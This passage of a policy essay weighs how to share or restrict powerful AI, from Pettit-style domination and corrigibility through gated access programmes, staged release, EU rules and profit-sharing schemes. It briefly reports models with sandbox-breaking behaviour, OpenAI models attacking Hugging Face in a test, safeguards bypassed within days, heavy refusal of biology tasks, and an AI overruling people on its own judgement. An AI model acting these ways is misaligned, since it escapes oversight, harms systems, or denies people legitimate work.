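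Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition. According to Pettit, one person dominates another by having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even without using it. A master therefore dominates a slave even if he gives no orders. A democratic government also interferes in people's lives, but its citizens can challenge its decisions and ultimately remove it from power. Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, and people would have every reason to flatter a superintelligence.

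Sparrow compares a Friendly AI that interferes only for people's good to a benevolent dictator. Even if it asked people what they wanted and carried out their decision, they could not make it stop if they later changed their minds. Sparrow thinks people would be at its mercy even if its designers guaranteed that it would never want to harm anyone, because it could harm them if it wanted to. To leave them free, it would have to be unable to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and permanently fixing its idea of human interests would be dangerous if that idea was even slightly wrong. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real possibility, people should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

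If he is right, giving everyone access doesn't help much, because each person's superintelligence could end up ruling them. Restriction could help more, because a system limited to suggesting drugs doesn't rule anybody, as long as the restriction holds.

One reply is that people value other things besides freedom from domination. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, and someone with a fatal disease might think their own situation qualifies. Governments or employers also already dominate many people. A friendly superintelligence might free them from those masters, so the fair comparison is between life under the superintelligence and the lives they have now.

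A second reply is that a superintelligence doesn't have to hold power over people. Sparrow assumes that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit it, but he describes this assumption as "an article of faith" among people who write about the subject. If engineers could build one that reliably accepted correction and shutdown, people could challenge and overrule its decisions, which is what Pettit asks of a government.

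The drawback of this second reply is that an AI that always accepts correction will also accept it from a dictator who controls the switch. Yudkowsky's ideal AI would do the friendly thing even when its makers were wrong, so it might refuse the dictator. But it would then be overruling people on its own judgement, and they would have to hope that its judgement stayed good.

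## Arrangements that combine openness with limits

Few people want to trust a superintelligence's judgement that far, and few want to publish one or leave it to a single company. Many proposals would therefore share only part of a powerful AI, such as its results, its safety methods or its profits. Others would share the whole system with some people first and everyone else later. Most of these compromises still need a controller to guard whatever stays private, but the amount of power they give that controller varies widely.

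### Publishing the results and keeping the system

The simplest compromise is to keep the AI private and publish what it finds. AlphaFold 2's predicted protein structures show how useful publishing the findings can be. In 2021 Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of them. A year later it covered more than 200 million proteins, nearly all that scientists had catalogued. Anyone who credits the source may use the structures for any purpose, including commercial drug development. A malaria researcher can look up a protein in seconds without owning a powerful computer.

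Google DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021, along with weights that people could use only for non-commercial work, and dropped that restriction in January 2022. It placed tighter limits on AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins attach to DNA and to drugs. When the program appeared in May 2024, scientists could use it only through a website, for a few predictions a day, with a limited choice of molecules and no commercial use. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter complaining that *Nature* had published the paper without the code. In November 2024 the company released the code for non-commercial use and began giving the weights to academics who apply and accept its terms, which forbid using the predictions to train a competing program.

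These limits mostly protect the business of Google DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, which uses the technology to develop drugs. They didn't hold back competitors for long. In the same month that academics got access to the weights, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a free program that they said was about as accurate and that companies could use too.

The owner of a superintelligence could keep it in a guarded laboratory and publish the cures it found. This would work best for results that other people can check, as biologists can check a predicted molecular structure by experiment. But the owner would choose which questions to ask and which answers to publish, and the public might never learn what else the AI had discovered. Publishing the discoveries also wouldn't help if the owner couldn't control the AI.

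### The first users of Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can instead limit who may use the system itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Willison (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model was general-purpose, but so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic wanted to give the industry time to prepare.

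About 50 organisations got access first. Anthropic added about 150 more in June, in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

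Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws within weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

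Repairs went much more slowly. By 22 May Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827, so less than 6% of the total were known to be fixed. It expected many more fixes within the usual 90 days, but some maintainers had already asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. With a wider release, people would have found more flaws, but maintainers would have had no more time to fix them.

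It's unclear how much of the benefit came from the restricted model, since partners might have found many of the same flaws with public models if they had looked as hard. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives one clue about a later version. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed flaws found by Mythos had escaped every other leading model it tried. The other models had together found the remaining five in six, so defenders without Mythos are at a disadvantage but can still find many flaws.

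Most defenders don't have access. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such capabilities. If 200,000 need them, the first 200 partners were one in a thousand of those. But in software, a few organisations with access can protect many people. For example, everyone who updates Firefox benefits from Mozilla's access.

Restricting access caused other problems. Anthropic at first limited what partners could tell outsiders about the flaws, then relaxed the rules after criticism, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that access to models has become a competitive advantage for security companies, and that AI developers now help decide who has it. The restrictions may also have failed on the day of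 the announcement, when a few outsiders reportedly gained access, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI admits far more people to Daybreak, its computer security programme, and gives them different levels of access. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reports that thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces use it, and that OpenAI has offered $1 billion in credits to help defenders pay.

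The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, makes some general models refuse less often when people are defending systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI lets individuals apply if they are at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. The upper tier, Daybreak Red, includes specialised models that can write working attacks for authorised tests. Only businesses can apply for it, and the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval. Paying doesn't guarantee admission to either tier.

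These rules leave out independent security researchers who test systems for a living. They can join Blue, but Blue doesn't reduce refusals on the latest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Small businesses that can't run the tools themselves can use OpenAI's partner programme, in which trained staff at a security company operate the model and the customer receives only the outcome. This lets more people benefit without being able to ask for an attack, though they depend on a second company as well as on OpenAI.

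OpenAI enforces all this by checking identities, limiting access to named workspaces and forbidding approved users to share access with outsiders. Vetting will always make mistakes in both directions. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of them want to do harm, and vetting catches nine of the ten but wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else. It would then admit one attacker and turn away about 500 honest people. The company can watch an attacker who uses today's models and close the account, but one attacker with access to a superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

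### Gated access in biology

OpenAI also has admission rules for GPT-Rosalind, its family of biology models, that come close to allowing only beneficial work. OpenAI's *Request access* lists "beneficial use" among its criteria, and applicants must be doing legitimate scientific research. At launch, only business customers in the United States could apply, according to The Decoder. By June, eligible organisations anywhere could apply (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*).

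OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers that an organisation can join. The Discovery tier offers an older model, with stricter monitoring, for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. The Research tier offers stronger models after a further review. University laboratories in the United States can apply through an academic plan, while laboratories elsewhere need a business agreement. An independent scientist has no obvious way to get access, and a member of an approved university may also lack it if the approval covers only another department.

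Anthropic's restrictions caused more anger because they applied to a model it had promoted for drug discovery. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described the backlash in June, when researchers learned that Claude Fable 5 would pass many biology and chemistry questions to an older model. Anthropic later made an offer to academic scientists, but still limited biologists and chemists to its less capable Opus models while it worked with the American government on an access programme. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program. The public version, Fable 5.2, still blocked most biology research tasks, although Help Net Security reports about 40% fewer biology blocks than before.

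There is less evidence of benefit in biology than in computer security. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, from Anthropic, gives the model a score of 85.1% on a test of designing proteins that bind to chosen targets, compared with 82.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. The 2.5-point gap understates how much a biologist would gain on this test from having the safeguards removed from an ordinary model, because people outside the programme can't use either of these models. But these scores don't show whether the vetted laboratories will produce better medicines.

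Managed access could also cover the specialised biological tools that universities and small companies make. In *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024) recommended trying this. A developer might let anyone use a low-risk tool but check the identity and purpose of people who want a more dangerous one. The *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2025), from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, put 13 of the 57 tools it assessed in its highest risk category, and eight of those were fully open, with no such checks.

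A student who builds a tool for a doctoral thesis can't vet its users for the next ten years, so a university or public agency would probably have to do it. Even then, people could rebuild many tools. At the computing prices that Maiwald and colleagues used, training their largest protein model from scratch would cost less than $20,000. Restricting access to a model that cheap mostly stops people who lack the skill or data to make their own.

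### Release by stages

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 gradually in 2019 because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, two larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, it studied how people used the smaller versions and worked with outside researchers on detecting machine-written text. It said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

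OpenAI enforced the delay by withholding the largest weights, but it couldn't stop others from training their own. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released a replica of the full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The fears about GPT-2 also turned out to be exaggerated, and many people concluded that the delay had been a publicity stunt. Developers of later models may still be right to delay a release, even if the danger doesn't materialise, because they have to decide before they know how dangerous the model is.

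Anthropic followed a similar sequence with a hosted model, opening Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after the first limited release of Mythos Preview. On 2 June, it had written that it lacked strong enough safeguards for such a release and knew of no other developer that had them. A week later, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had made the new model "safe for general use". Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards within days, and Anthropic could add a new filter only because it had kept the weights private.

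Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, defends delay on different grounds in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She argues that dangerous capabilities will spread as they get cheaper, and that society should use the time before then, an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. A developer that accepts this argument could publish its weights when defences are ready, instead of after a fixed number of months.

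A developer could test whether software defences are ready by running its model on the world's most widely used programs, and publish the weights once the model finds few serious unrepaired flaws. Mozilla's experience suggests that this would take a long time. Its engineer Brian Grinstead said that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler flaws in Firefox, yet Mythos 5.2 still found them at roughly twice the rate of its predecessor, according to Help Net Security, so software that is ready for one model may not be ready for the next. Nobody could run an equivalent test for a superintelligence, since it might invent kinds of attack that people don't know how to look for.

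Developers could also release weights only when similar ones are already public. This protects a developer from the charge of adding to the danger, and it lets researchers study slightly older systems at little extra risk. In August 2025, for example, Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which had been its best model the year before. But if every developer waits for another to go first, the least careful one determines when the first release happens, and the others can then follow.

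Any gradual release relies on its early stages being safe. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any stage of release. A superintelligence could be most dangerous at this point, when only its makers have it.

### The marginal-risk test

Whether a release makes things worse depends on what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A foundation model is a general model that people can adapt to many tasks. Anyone who claims that open models create some danger should:

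1. describe the threat, including who would carry it out and how;
2. work out how serious the risk would be without open models;
3. describe the defences that already exist;
4. show how much open models add to the risk;
5. consider how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Criminals, for example, wrote fraudulent emails long before AI, and a browser that blocks a fake bank's website works whether a person or a machine wrote the email. An open model might make the emails more convincing but add little to the number of successful frauds. Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the research they examined skipped some of these steps, so it couldn't show how much risk open models add. They took the added risk seriously for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce.

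The test is useful against lazy arguments, because someone who says that a model can explain how a virus spreads should have to show that the explanation isn't already available in a library. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can accumulate, as OpenAI's researchers warned about gpt-oss.

The test also works badly when several developers decide at about the same time. Suppose ten companies have equally dangerous models and each has a 50% chance of publishing its weights this year. For any one company, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the other nine will publish, so its own release seems to add almost no danger. All ten can reason this way and be right about their own small effect, even though there would be no danger if none of them published.

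One solution is to keep the baseline fixed. For example, a regulator could compare every new model with what people could do at the start of 2026 and refuse any release that took the total increase above some limit. Developers could also set an absolute limit, as OpenAI did when it required gpt-oss to stay below its High threshold even after hostile training. Neither solution determines where the limit should be. The marginal-risk test would probably give a clear result anyway for at least the first superintelligence, since nothing comparable would yet be public.

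### Sharing safety methods and goals

A developer can also keep its capabilities private while publishing its safety research, its plans and the values it is trying to build in. Bostrom favours this, partly because it gives rivals less reason to cut corners.

He is less sure about openness about what a system can do and how fast it is improving. Such openness would help governments prepare, but it would also show them when to seize a project, and a government might use its control of the project well or badly. Companies that know how close their rivals are may also cut corners to keep up, as in the mathematical model of the race he developed with Armstrong and Shulman.

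Bostrom suggests ways to reduce that pressure without sharing code, such as joint research, promises to collaborate, and companies owning shares in one another. A neutral third party could monitor everyone's progress and help settle disagreements. The race model gives a rough idea of how much shared ownership might help. Suppose five teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and ability matters twice as much as cutting corners. The chance of disaster is then 60%. If shared ownership gave each team 30% of the value of a rival's success, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.7, and the chance of disaster to 1 − 2/(0.7 × 5), or about 43%.

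In practice, it's difficult to share safety methods without sharing capabilities. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed a way to train AI from people's judgements, partly as safety research. The method later helped turn language models into popular commercial products. Published goals are also easy to ignore. Outsiders can hold a company to its stated plans only if someone independent can see what it is doing, and the company can still change those plans when they become inconvenient.

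Bostrom thinks that being open now and secretive later might do little harm if dangerous AI is still far off, because the knowledge would probably spread anyway before then. But he also says that opening a closed project may be easier than closing an open one, which is a reason for a cautious developer to start closed.

### Open models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places fewer requirements on open models than on closed ones. Developers of general-purpose models must generally write technical documentation for regulators and give information about the models to businesses that build on them. A developer is exempt from both requirements if it publishes a model's weights, with information about the model's design and use, under a free and open-source licence. It must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data.

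The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, the same figure that triggers the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model if it is capable enough, so an open superintelligence would almost certainly lose the exemption. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not the weights are public.

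The Commission's July 2025 guidelines narrow the exemption further. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify, and neither does a model that the developer charges for. A developer that released a model openly but limited its use to one purpose, such as medical research, would therefore still have the full set of duties.

The Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has less power over the models themselves:

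- Very capable models can stay under the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that took about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the amount that triggers the presumption.
- Under the guidelines, someone who alters a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original computing power. People have removed safeguards with less than 1%.
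- The Commission can demand that a developer recall a dangerous model, but nobody can recall copies of published weights.

### Sharing the money

Most people who want access to a superintelligence want the cures and wealth it could produce, not the model's weights. A company could share those benefits while keeping control of the system, which is close to what Sutskever meant when he said that everyone should benefit from OpenAI's results.

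OpenAI now has a formal arrangement of this kind. When it reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit parent became the OpenAI Foundation and held about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. It also appoints the company's directors.

That is about half of what America's National Institutes of Health spend in a year. If all of it went to ordinary drug development at $2 billion a drug, it would produce about 12 drugs. The promise has no deadline. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the foundation, can do more to stop it from misusing its assets than to make it spend them wisely. The foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's success, so its aim of curing disease gives it a reason to want OpenAI to win the AI race, even when slowing down would be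 safer.

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies sign binding agreements to give away part of any profits large enough to make up a substantial share of the world economy. Suppose a company agrees to give away half of its profits above 1% of world output, or about $1.1 trillion. If it makes a profit of $2.1 trillion, it owes $500 billion, or about $60 for every person alive. The company loses little by signing today, because its profits will probably never reach the threshold.

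The agreement's weak point is that it relies on courts to enforce it. A company with a superintelligence might be able to ignore a court, hide its profits or persuade a government to change the law. The agreement is most likely to hold if the transition is gradual and governments remain stronger than companies. It also shares money but not power, so people who receive payments still depend on the superintelligence's owner, much as Sparrow's contented pets depend on their master.

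### Public and multinational ownership

Public ownership would give people some control over a superintelligence as well as a share of its benefits. Switzerland has tried public ownership of AI on a small scale. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built a language model called Apertus, and in September 2025 they released its weights, its training code and details of its data. A public body can be this open with Apertus because the model is far behind the best commercial ones. A public body that owned a superintelligence would have to decide whether to publish it, just as a company would.

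Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a much stronger institution in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Governments would set up one secure international laboratory, and nobody else would be allowed to build the most advanced AI. The laboratory would put safety first and share the benefits among the members. With no rivals, it could take as long as it needed to develop a control system. It would also be a monopoly, with all the dangers Naam sees in one, and would depend on the same inspections of chips and data centres as a ban.

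Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) looks at an earlier joint monopoly run by governments, the consortium that the United States and ten other countries founded in 1964 to build a global satellite network. Each member's voting power depended on how much it invested. The United States began with a 61% share and kept most of the control, but more than 100 countries eventually joined and its share fell well below half. The United States had a reason to join because it gained partners and customers, and the other members got a service they couldn't have built alone.

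A similar bargain over AI might appeal to the Netherlands and Taiwan, which could offer their role in making advanced chips in exchange for votes. It would be harder to arrange with China, which has its own leading developers and little reason to accept an American majority. Sharing a superintelligence might also mean giving up a decisive military advantage, whereas sharing satellites took nothing away from the American army.
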